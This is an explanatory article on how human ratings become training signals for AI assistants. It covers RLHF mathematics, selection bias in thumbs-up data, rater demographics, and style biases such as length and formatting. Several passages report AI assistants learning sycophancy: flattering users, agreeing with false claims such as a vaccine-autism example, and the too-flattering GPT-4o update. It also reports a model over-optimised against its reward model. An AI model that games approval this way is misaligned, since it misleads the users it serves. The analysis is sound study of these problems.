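# Quality and bias of human feedback signals for training AI assistants

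## How human feedback becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Companies first train the model on enormous collections of text, then on people's judgements of its answers. A *feedback signal* is any human reaction to an answer that a company records and uses to train or select a model, such as a paid worker's judgement that one answer is better than another, a user's thumbs-up, or the fact that a user kept chatting. A *rater* is anyone whose judgement becomes such a signal.

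Human feedback did much to make language models usable, but it has known faults. People often rate agreement and praise highly, even where a correction would serve them better, so training toward high ratings can teach a model to agree and to praise. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. The wider question is how far approval (how favourably someone rates an answer at the time) can stand in for benefit (how well the answer serves that person in the end). The answer depends partly on how training turns ratings into changes in a model's behaviour.

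The core method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its modern form to a 2017 experiment in which people compared short clips of software agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard way to apply the method to language models in 2022, and ChatGPT followed the same approach later that year. The method is appealing because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one or define "good" in a formula.

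### Who reacts, when, and in what form

Paid annotators mostly give *preference comparisons*. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better answer, following the company's written instructions. Some early projects used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint for ties. Lambert notes that developers reduced these ratings to "A is better" or "B is better" before training, which discarded most of the detail. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, because the annotator only has to judge it better than the other one.

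Users can also rate a single answer by tapping a thumb or a heart while doing something else, though more often they tap nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that companies have good reasons to want these ratings, since they are free, pleasing users suits the company's commercial interest, and the ratings could help tailor the assistant to each person. Users also judge answers to their own questions, while annotators may judge answers to questions someone else wrote. Lambert, crediting John Schulman as the inspiration, asks whether the same person should write a prompt and judge the answers, since separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy.

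The third source is user behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Asking for a fresh answer to the same prompt is another such signal. Users don't mean these acts as ratings, so the developer has to guess what they imply about the answer. A request for a fresh answer may mean that the first was poor, or that the user wanted two to choose from. Han and colleagues recommend signals that are plentiful, correlate with long-term satisfaction, and are clearly positive or negative. They also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether someone is still a user later on, are much harder to predict from the answers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether answers benefit users, because the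 effects of advice often show up late.

Researchers do not use terms for feedback consistently. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reports a common division between *explicit* feedback, which a person gives consciously, and *implicit* feedback, which a system infers from other behaviour. A heart is explicit by that definition, yet Han and colleagues call their heart data implicit. The categories also overlap in practice. ChatGPT has at times shown ordinary users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, so preference comparisons can also come from unpaid users.

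### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that went through later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

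In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. About 10,000 examples were enough for InstructGPT. The resulting model replies in the right format and becomes the baseline for measuring all later changes.

The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each prompt, annotators compare them, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the annotators' choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the reward, for each pair of prompt and answer. Developers trained InstructGPT's reward model on answers to 33,000 prompts. They use a reward model because paying people to score every answer during the next stage would cost far too much.

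The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The assistant in training, which researchers call the *policy* and treat as a probability distribution over possible answers, writes answers to another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each answer gets a single score, so if it contains nine sound sentences and one flattering one, the score doesn't show how much each sentence contributed.

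Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-N* sampling, they generate N answers to a prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest, to show to a user or use as a new training example. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

### The arithmetic of a comparison

To turn choices into numbers, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a simple picture of a rater. Each answer has a true reward. The rater perceives that reward plus a random disturbance and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution,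 then the chance that the rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Suppose 62% of raters prefer A. Solving for the gap gives $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.62/0.38)$, which is about 0.5. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 95% majority gives about 2.9.

The reward model learns the gap between its scores for responses A and B from annotators' choices. Each choice moves the gap in favour of the response picked, and the move is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. If annotators pick A 62% of the time, these moves balance out when the model gives A a 62% probability of being picked.

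Only the gap between the two rewards matters, because adding ten points to both doesn't change the formula's predictions. The gap measures how consistently raters choose A, not how much better A is. If 95% of raters prefer the tidier of two equally sound answers, the gap is 2.9. If 62% notice a dangerous mistake in one of two medical answers and choose the other, the gap is 0.5. The formula also assumes that all raters share one reward, so it treats the 38% who chose the answer with the mistake as having misperceived that reward, even if they wanted something else.

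During reinforcement learning, developers do not let the policy chase reward without limit. The reward model is only an approximation, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, note that maximising its score alone can cost even grammatical text. So developers subtract a *drift penalty*:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

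The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over the policy's answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

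The same two answers show the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the reward gap is the 0.5 that came from a 62% majority. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A about 62% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A more than 99% of the time, so a modest preference among raters becomes an almost fixed choice for the assistant.

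### Why a thumb does not fit, and two remedies

The Bradley-Terry formula requires two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. Williams and colleagues observe that companies generally get free feedback only as these single ratings. Pairing a liked answer to one prompt with a disliked answer to another does not solve this problem, because the prompt also affects the rating. Someone who asked for a birthday poem was probably going to be pleased, and someone asking about a rejected insurance claim probably was not. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the prompt's effect on their mood raises or lowers both scores equally and cancels out, but that effect remains in a single rating.

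One remedy is to give up on gaps and predict the reaction itself. Han and colleagues trained a classifier, a *user-signal reward model*, to estimate the probability $p$ that an answer in Meta's assistant would receive a heart. Writing $s = 1$ for a heart and $s = 0$ for none, training minimises the *binary cross-entropy*:

$$-\left[\, s \ln p + (1-s)\ln(1-p) \,\right]$$

If the classifier predicts a 0.8 chance that the user will tap the heart, the loss is 0.22 if the user does and 1.61 if not, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A label of zero can mean that the user disliked the answer, was indifferent to it, or never taps anything. After training, the classifier's output can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, just as an ordinary reward model's does. The policy is then choosing among answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's own effect on the chance of a heart matters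 less, provided the classifier has learned to tell a pleasing answer from a pleasant topic.

The other remedy, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs no reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO compares how much likelier an answer has become since the start of training with how far the policy has drifted overall. Training is meant to move an answer above this reference level if it received a thumbs-up and below it if it received a thumbs-down. Making everything more extreme does not help, because the reference level rises too, so the policy has to learn what is particular to the liked answers.

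KTO's value curve is S-shaped, so examples far from the reference level in either direction have almost no further influence on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, since a thumbs-up on an answer the policy scores very low may well be a mistake. However, training can also skip examples that are hard but correct. Developers can weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down differently, which matters when one is ten times as common as the other. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that KTO, applied to a yes-or-no classifier, is a variant of binary cross-entropy.

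In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO although it used only "good" and "bad" labels. The researchers made most of those labels by splitting existing comparisons, marking every winner good and every loser bad, rather than by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. In a stricter test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model's answers then beat reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO, with margins of error of nearly four points on each figure. So training can work without paired answers, at least on tidy data. However, no loss function can establish whether a real user's thumbs-up means the answer was good.

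### Training on feedback and launching on feedback

Companies also use these same reactions to decide which model to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses. During reinforcement learning, reward signals from several sources shape the model. Once a candidate looks promising, the company runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results inform the choice between finished models but don't change the models themselves.

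Han and colleagues used their heart classifier's score both as a training reward and to estimate in advance whether a new model would get more or fewer hearts, so that Meta could hold back one that would do worse. They advise using the score for such decisions only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because it mainly captures positive tone.

A launch test can catch a training error only if it measures something that training did not already increase. If developers use thumbs ratings for both training and testing, a model that has learned to please will pass. OpenAI did this with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too flattering. Choosing which model to launch is also a form of *optimisation pressure*, the force with which a process favours high-scoring answers. A company that builds ten candidate models and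 ships the best-liked one is running best-of-N on whole models, even if its training data included no thumbs ratings.

### How much of the work people still do

Human feedback is no longer the only source of reward, and it is probably not the largest by volume. Companies also generate training data from written specifications of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. AI models compare or grade answers in place of people. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result, so no person or model has to judge it.

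The laboratories' documents describe a mixture of human and other sources without giving proportions. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Its example answers for fine-tuning come from "humans or existing models". At Meta, Han and colleagues based all three of their rewards on human feedback: annotators' comparisons for helpfulness, annotators' safety judgements, and users' heart reactions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, says that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that such feedback "continues to play a central role".

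Lambert, who has built open models and surveyed the published recipes, reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did most of its reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then added preference-based reward models in a last stage to improve general behaviour. Lambert also reports that academic groups get similar results when AI judges replace humans in comparing responses, while leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. The exact balance of human and AI comparisons in the newest models is not public. People also still read user data. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that humans read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin,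 2026) describes the readers as paid contractors.

If checkable tasks are now graded automatically, human judgement has the most influence in areas that can't be checked, such as tone, tact, personal advice, and how to respond to someone's plan or grief. In these areas, a pleasing answer can also most easily differ from a useful one.

### Noise and bias

Ratings can contain two kinds of error. *Random error*, or noise, shifts individual ratings in no consistent direction, such as when a rater is tired, misreads a line, or taps the wrong icon. A larger dataset helps average out this noise, but it doesn't remove *systematic bias*, which shifts many ratings in the same direction.

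Collecting more ratings reduces random error but does not remove a bias that raters share. For example, two answers might serve the user equally well, but only answer B includes a compliment. If raters choose at random, B should win half the time. Its measured share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 ratings, and by about half a point in a sample of 10,000. If one rater in ten always picks the compliment and the rest still choose at random, B's expected share rises to 55%. That preference is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 ratings. With 10,000 it is unmistakable, and the reward model learns a stable bonus of 0.2 for compliments.

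If raters press the wrong button one time in ten, this noise pulls every majority toward 50% and shrinks the reward gaps, but the better-liked answer stays ahead, whereas bias can reverse the order. KTO discounts implausible examples, which helps with occasional random errors but does not correct a bias shared by thousands of raters, because a shared bias looks exactly like a preference in the data.

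Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", and AI-generated preference data the opposite. That may be true as a comparison, but Lambert also lists sycophancy, length and formatting among the biases that human comparisons pass on to models. Whether human data is biased also depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. A rater's fondness for compliments is accurate information about what people approve of, so it is a bias only if the rating is meant to measure benefit instead of approval.

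## What a thumbs-up records: who rates, when, and about what

A thumbs-up takes a second to give, and most people never give one. It depends on two things: the user liked the answer, and the user then bothered to rate it. Call a user *satisfied* if they approve of an answer at the time, whether or not they ever show it. Leaving aside accidental taps,

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = P(\text{satisfied}) \times P(\text{rates} \mid \text{satisfied})$$

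where the vertical bar means "given that the user is". A company wants to know how many users are satisfied, but its logs contain only the product. If every satisfied user were equally willing to rate, this would hardly matter. The better-liked answers would still collect more thumbs, and the company would only have to wait longer for enough data. But willingness to rate varies with the topic, the user's mood and the person, so the rated answers are not a fair sample of all answers. This is *selection bias*, and it would exist even if every rater were a perfect judge and nobody cared for flattery.

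### How rarely people rate, and why

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's general assistant react with a heart even less often, to about 0.1% of messages, according to Han and colleagues. Meta's older chatbot, BlenderBot 3, received positive reactions to about 4% of its messages. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that BlenderBot 3's users may have reacted only to the very best and very worst messages, in which case the chatbot could be much less helpful than its ratings suggest.

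The most likely reason users rarely rate answers is that they gain almost nothing from it. Nam and colleagues blame a lack of motivation to interrupt work. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite workplace research showing that people give detailed feedback only if they expect it to be worth the thought, time and social awkwardness. They also interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, one of which was the difficulty of verifying an answer. Verification is probably harder for some topics than for others. People often ask a factual question because they don't know the answer, so they can't readily judge the reply, whereas someone who wanted cheering up knows at once whether it worked.

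The balance between praise and complaint also depends on the setting. A developer whose code still fails has a reason to say so, because the next attempt may fix it, while a developer whose code works just moves on. When Nam and colleagues ran automatic sentiment analysis on the developers' follow-up messages, it classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. This doesn't mean the assistant failed seven times as often as it succeeded. In social chat, users may have more reason to give praise, since a heart is itself a friendly gesture. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in chats that involve bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing.

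People may give those answers more hearts partly because they like them more, but satisfaction can't exceed 100%. If factual answers satisfy at least half of the people who ask for them, higher satisfaction with other answers could at most double the rate of hearts. Any difference beyond that has to come from willingness to rate.

### How the worse product gets the better ratings

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 factual answers and 10,000 replies in warm, personal chat. The numbers below are invented, but the rating rates are of the same order of magnitude as the real ones above.

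| | Factual answers | Warm chat |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 9,000 (90%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Satisfied users who press thumbs-up | 45 (0.5%) | 210 (3%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 1,000 (10%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Dissatisfied users who press thumbs-down | 20 (2%) | 60 (2%) |
| Positive share of all ratings | 69% | 78% |

Warm chat disappoints three times as many people as factual answers do, yet it still looks better in the ratings. Counting only thumbs-up increases the distortion, because chat gets 210 and factual answers get 45. A classifier that treats every unrated answer as a zero, as Meta's does, would predict a 2.1% chance of a thumbs-up for chat and 0.45% for factual answers.

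The cause is easier to see in the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down:

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{u}{d}$$

Here $s$ is the share of users who are satisfied, $u$ is the chance that a satisfied user presses thumbs-up, and $d$ is the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down. The company wants to know $s/(1-s)$, but the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down multiplies it by $u/d$, which describes only rating habits. The ratio is 9 × 0.25, or 2.25, for factual answers and 2.33 × 1.5, or 3.5, for chat. Factual answers would have the higher ratio only if satisfied chat users pressed thumbs-up less than about 1.9% of the time.

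An A/B test does not remove the problem. Random assignment gives both versions of a model the same mix of people, including the same share of habitual raters, but it can't control for how the answers themselves affect people's readiness to rate. If a new version is chattier, $u$ may rise while $s$ stays the same or falls, and the new version wins the test.

### Which answer the rating is about

A company also has to decide what a rating refers to. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin for donating chats to researchers, which lets users rate a whole conversation or, in one interface, each response. Commercial assistants usually attach the rating to one answer, but the user may be reacting to the whole conversation up to that point. Someone who spends six turns getting a travel plan right and then taps the thumbs-up under the last message could be rating the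 plan, the assistant's patience, or only that message.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this problem. It covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which people chat with for entertainment and company. The team aimed to increase engagement and trained classifiers to predict five user signals: a new message within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback.

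The classifiers for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up looked the most reliable. Their scores correlated highly with scores from the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so these signals carry information about quality. (Continuing can also be a sign of trouble. In Google's logs, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.) The team still judged reward models trained on user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

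Timing was one source of bias. Users often gave no thumb to an early clarifying question and rated the concrete answer that came later. The data counted the question as a failure, even though it may have made the good answer possible, so the thumbs-up classifier favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thanks or good night, and the classifier learned to reward pleasantries. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

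The ratio of positive to negative labels also varied greatly between types of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict ratings fairly well from the type of task alone, regardless of the quality of the answer. This is the same problem as in the invented example above, but in a live product. Finally, the models gave too much weight to how pleased the user sounded in earlier turns and too little to the latest answer.

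Nie and colleagues call their work a small-scale study and give no figures for the size of these biases. An experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that the trouble lies more in how users' thumbs are collected than in the good-or-bad format. Like the KTO tests, it used single good-or-bad labels made from annotators' comparisons, and the resulting classifier was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a reward model trained on the full pairs. But in that dataset a paid annotator had judged every answer and each label referred to the latest response, and neither is true of thumbs from real users.

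### The failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues released version 12 of their model in November 2024. Before each release, they computed a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer above the old one's. Version 12 won on 70.7% of prompts from real users, the highest of any version, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers.

The team then ran its usual seven-day A/B test, which measured breadth and depth. *Breadth* is how regularly people used the characters during the week, and *depth* is how much people used them if they used them at all. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, although the reward model had predicted a large improvement.

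The paper attributes the episode to overfitting. Training had pushed the policy toward unusual answers that the reward model scored highly but couldn't judge reliably. The paper does not say that version 12 trained on thumbs ratings, and the main reward throughout the project came from annotators' comparisons, so the episode is evidence about strong optimisation against a learned reward in general. Still, it made the team warier of user signals, and the paper cites it alongside the four biases as a reason to keep those signals out of reinforcement learning.

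The team uses the classifiers for continuing and thumbs-up only to help rank candidate answers in best-of-N sampling, which supplies new training examples. This limits their influence, because ranking can only choose among answers that a model already produces. It should also reduce the biases from task type and the user's earlier mood, since both are the same for every candidate. The biases against clarifying questions and toward warm farewells remain, because candidates can differ in whether they ask a question or say goodnight.

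Nie and colleagues also adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They write that later versions respected this limit, but their results show that version 14 won 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest rise in breadth, 8.8%. The limit is therefore a rule of thumb at best. A wide gap between win rates on user and internal prompts seems a better warning sign, since version 14 also won on internal prompts, at 57.3%, while version 12 lost on them.

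### Who the raters are

Companies publish very little about which users rate responses. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Feedback habits differed little between demographic groups. Of the 78 people who had never given feedback, about a third did not know they could. The survey can't be used to estimate how common rating is, because the researchers sought people who gave feedback and recruited partly on AI forums. The respondents were also early adopters, and ChatGPT's users today are far more varied.

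Even a weak tendency among heavy users strongly affects the data, because they have many more chances to rate. Someone who holds ten conversations a day and rates one in ten contributes about 365 ratings a year, while someone who holds three a week and rates one in a hundred contributes one or two.

Paid annotation can be just as concentrated. One of the best-known public datasets, released by Anthropic in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, or nearly 1,500 each on average. It doesn't record which person made which comparison, so nobody can check whether a few annotators with unusual tastes shaped the result.

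*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) includes ratings from 1,500 participants, with samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States, and links every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the rater. The researchers did not tell participants what makes an answer good, because they wanted the participants' own views. However, only one person judged each prompt, so if older participants preferred different answers, the reason could be their tastes or the things they asked about.

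*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for instance between religious tradition and secular reasoning, or between personal freedom and security. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss, and some people would want a reply that affirms their faith while others would want a secular one. In every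 country, choices varied widely around a balanced middle. A company that collected the right number of ratings from each country would still miss most of this variation, because it occurs among people within each country. Since the survey used answers selected to differ in values, it probably overstates how much people disagree about, say, a recipe or a bug fix.

Newer data suggest that age matters more than politics or ethnicity to which models raters prefer. HUMAINE is a leaderboard on which people compare models and report their background. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares each model's rank within a group with its overall rank, and finds an average difference of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political affiliations and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did better with older raters. Rankings from smaller samples are less stable,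 so some difference would appear even if all groups agreed. The contrast between age and the other two is therefore more informative than the 2.8 itself. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds starker disagreement in data from LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models. Groups there differed substantially over which of two models was better, so the winner when votes are pooled depends on which group casts more of them.

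Differences in taste are hard to tell from noise. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers and trained reward models on the results. The models predicted about 71% of the choices on which all three agreed, but only about 60% of the choices of one annotator picked at random, barely better than an untrained model. The researchers treat this gap as noise in the labels, but some of it may come from annotators whose preferences consistently differ.

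### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters who reach too few young people give each young respondent more weight. A company can do the same with ratings by dividing each count by the chance that such a user would have rated. In the invented example, dividing the 45 thumbs-up by 0.005 gives 9,000 satisfied users, and dividing the 20 thumbs-down by 0.02 gives 1,000 dissatisfied ones, which recovers the true satisfaction rate of 90%. The same calculation for warm chat recovers the true 70%.

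Nobody knows those chances. The logs show that users rated 0.65% of factual answers and 2.7% of chat replies, but not how many of the users who didn't rate were satisfied. If the company uses these rates to weight the ratings, each topic gets its fair share of influence on the total, but factual answers still score 69% and chat still scores 78%. To learn more, it would have to ask a random sample of users directly, and many of them would not reply either.

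Reweighting can correct for too many ratings from daily users, from one country or on one popular topic, as long as the raters in each group resemble its non-raters. It fails when people's decision to rate depends on their satisfaction. If, among Brazilian students with homework questions, the annoyed ones rate answers and the contented ones don't, giving this group more weight only amplifies the annoyed students' ratings.

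The correction also magnifies mistakes. Each thumbs-up on a factual answer in the example counts as 200 satisfied users, even if someone clicked it by accident. Among the HUMAINE votes that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* analyses, the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 and the smallest 1,392. Giving the two groups equal influence means counting each vote from the smallest about ten times. Statistics can't settle whether they should have equal influence. A company could weight its ratings to match its current users, a country's population or the whole world, and each choice could favour a different model.

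Reweighting ratings cannot correct some errors. If a clarifying question early in a conversation leads to a thumbs-up at the end, changing the weight of that thumbs-up does not credit the question. Reweighting also cannot reveal a preference for an answer that nobody saw. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one leaned toward traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across 21 models. They then tried to train models toward particular values on PRISM's prompts and answers, with an AI judge choosing the preferred answer every time. Although the judge would choose traditional answers, the fine-tuned models barely improved on chance because the candidates were too alike. When the researchers instead had one model write four deliberately different answers to each prompt, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

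Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would include users' misjudgements. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. In the ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, users could not change a rating after submitting it, so a developer who found an error in the answer a week later could not withdraw the thumbs-up.

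## What raters reward besides correctness: length, confidence and agreement

Raters also reward qualities that don't make an answer more correct. They tend to favour answers that are long, neatly formatted and confident in tone, and answers that agree with them. Developers can partly correct for length and formatting, because a program can count words and headings. Agreement is harder to correct for, because users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them.

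### Length, formatting and confidence

Much of the evidence on style comes from LMArena and similar voting sites, known as arenas, where visitors compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers won more often if they were longer, contained more bold text or used a more varied vocabulary.

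To separate a model's quality from its style, arenas can add style to the Bradley-Terry formula. LMArena did this in 2024 for length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues extended the method to vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in a feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with votes. The leaderboard estimates all the strengths and style effects together, then ranks models by $\beta$ alone. The adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style.

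On Compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning when the researchers looked at bold text alone. The figure fell to 19% when they included other formatting, and to 11% when they also included length and language. The estimate shrinks because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so the votes cannot fully separate these effects. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to about 53%. The same calculation gives about 52% for length and 54% for varied vocabulary.

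These effects are small for a single vote, but the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places. But Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking matched outside tests of capability better than the raw one. A longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove real differences in quality along with bias. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

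The preference for length also depends on how raters work. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken conversation, length bias was 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for AI judges. In *SocialArena* (2026), where annotators compared role-play replies, the longer reply won only 51% of the time. Those replies were short, and the annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. Any of these conditions could have weakened the preference, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. Working conditions can also introduce other biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that conditions annotators share may push their judgements in the same direction, and that checking whether annotators agree with one another will not remove such a bias.

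Few recent studies measure how much people favour a confident answer over a hesitant one with the same content. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for biases toward assertiveness, length and an air of authority, but in reward models, not human raters. Raters tend to favour longer, more heavily formatted answers, but they often choose otherwise. The paper also includes a test set of LMArena votes in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and at least as heavily formatted.

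### What counts as sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval "in unwanted ways", but this leaves open which ways are unwanted. A more exact definition is agreeing with or praising the user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or criticism. *Warranted agreement* is agreement that is right because the user's claim is valid or the preference is the user's own. For example, an assistant that helps someone plan the small wedding they want is not flattering them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, make nearly the same distinction.

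Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on the user's claim as well as on the answer. A test that simply penalized agreement would give a perfect score to an assistant that contradicted everyone. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept a user's correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

Politeness and empathy are different from agreement, though one answer can contain all three. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a tenant writes that a landlord ignored black mould for six months and that their daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. An assistant shows empathy by saying it is sorry about the daughter, and warranted agreement by accepting that the anger makes sense. Encouraging the fake accounts would be sycophancy. The better answer in the example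 proposes one honest, documented review and a report to the housing authorities.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define sycophancy more broadly. They borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the self-image a person wants to maintain in company, and define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. They count answers that validate the user's feelings, avoid clear advice, or accept the user's framing of a problem. They acknowledge that all three can be appropriate, so a high rate of such answers does not by itself show sycophancy in the narrower sense.

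The narrower definition is easiest to apply to a false factual claim. Suppose a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks how. Strong evidence refutes the claim, so the answer should say so. In the Meta team's example of a sycophantic reply, the assistant mentions various theories and calls the science "complex and still debated". It never tells the user they are right, but the reply still counts as agreement because it does not correct the false claim. An assistant can also agree by staying silent, as when it drafts a job application that exaggerates the user's qualifications and does not mention the problem.

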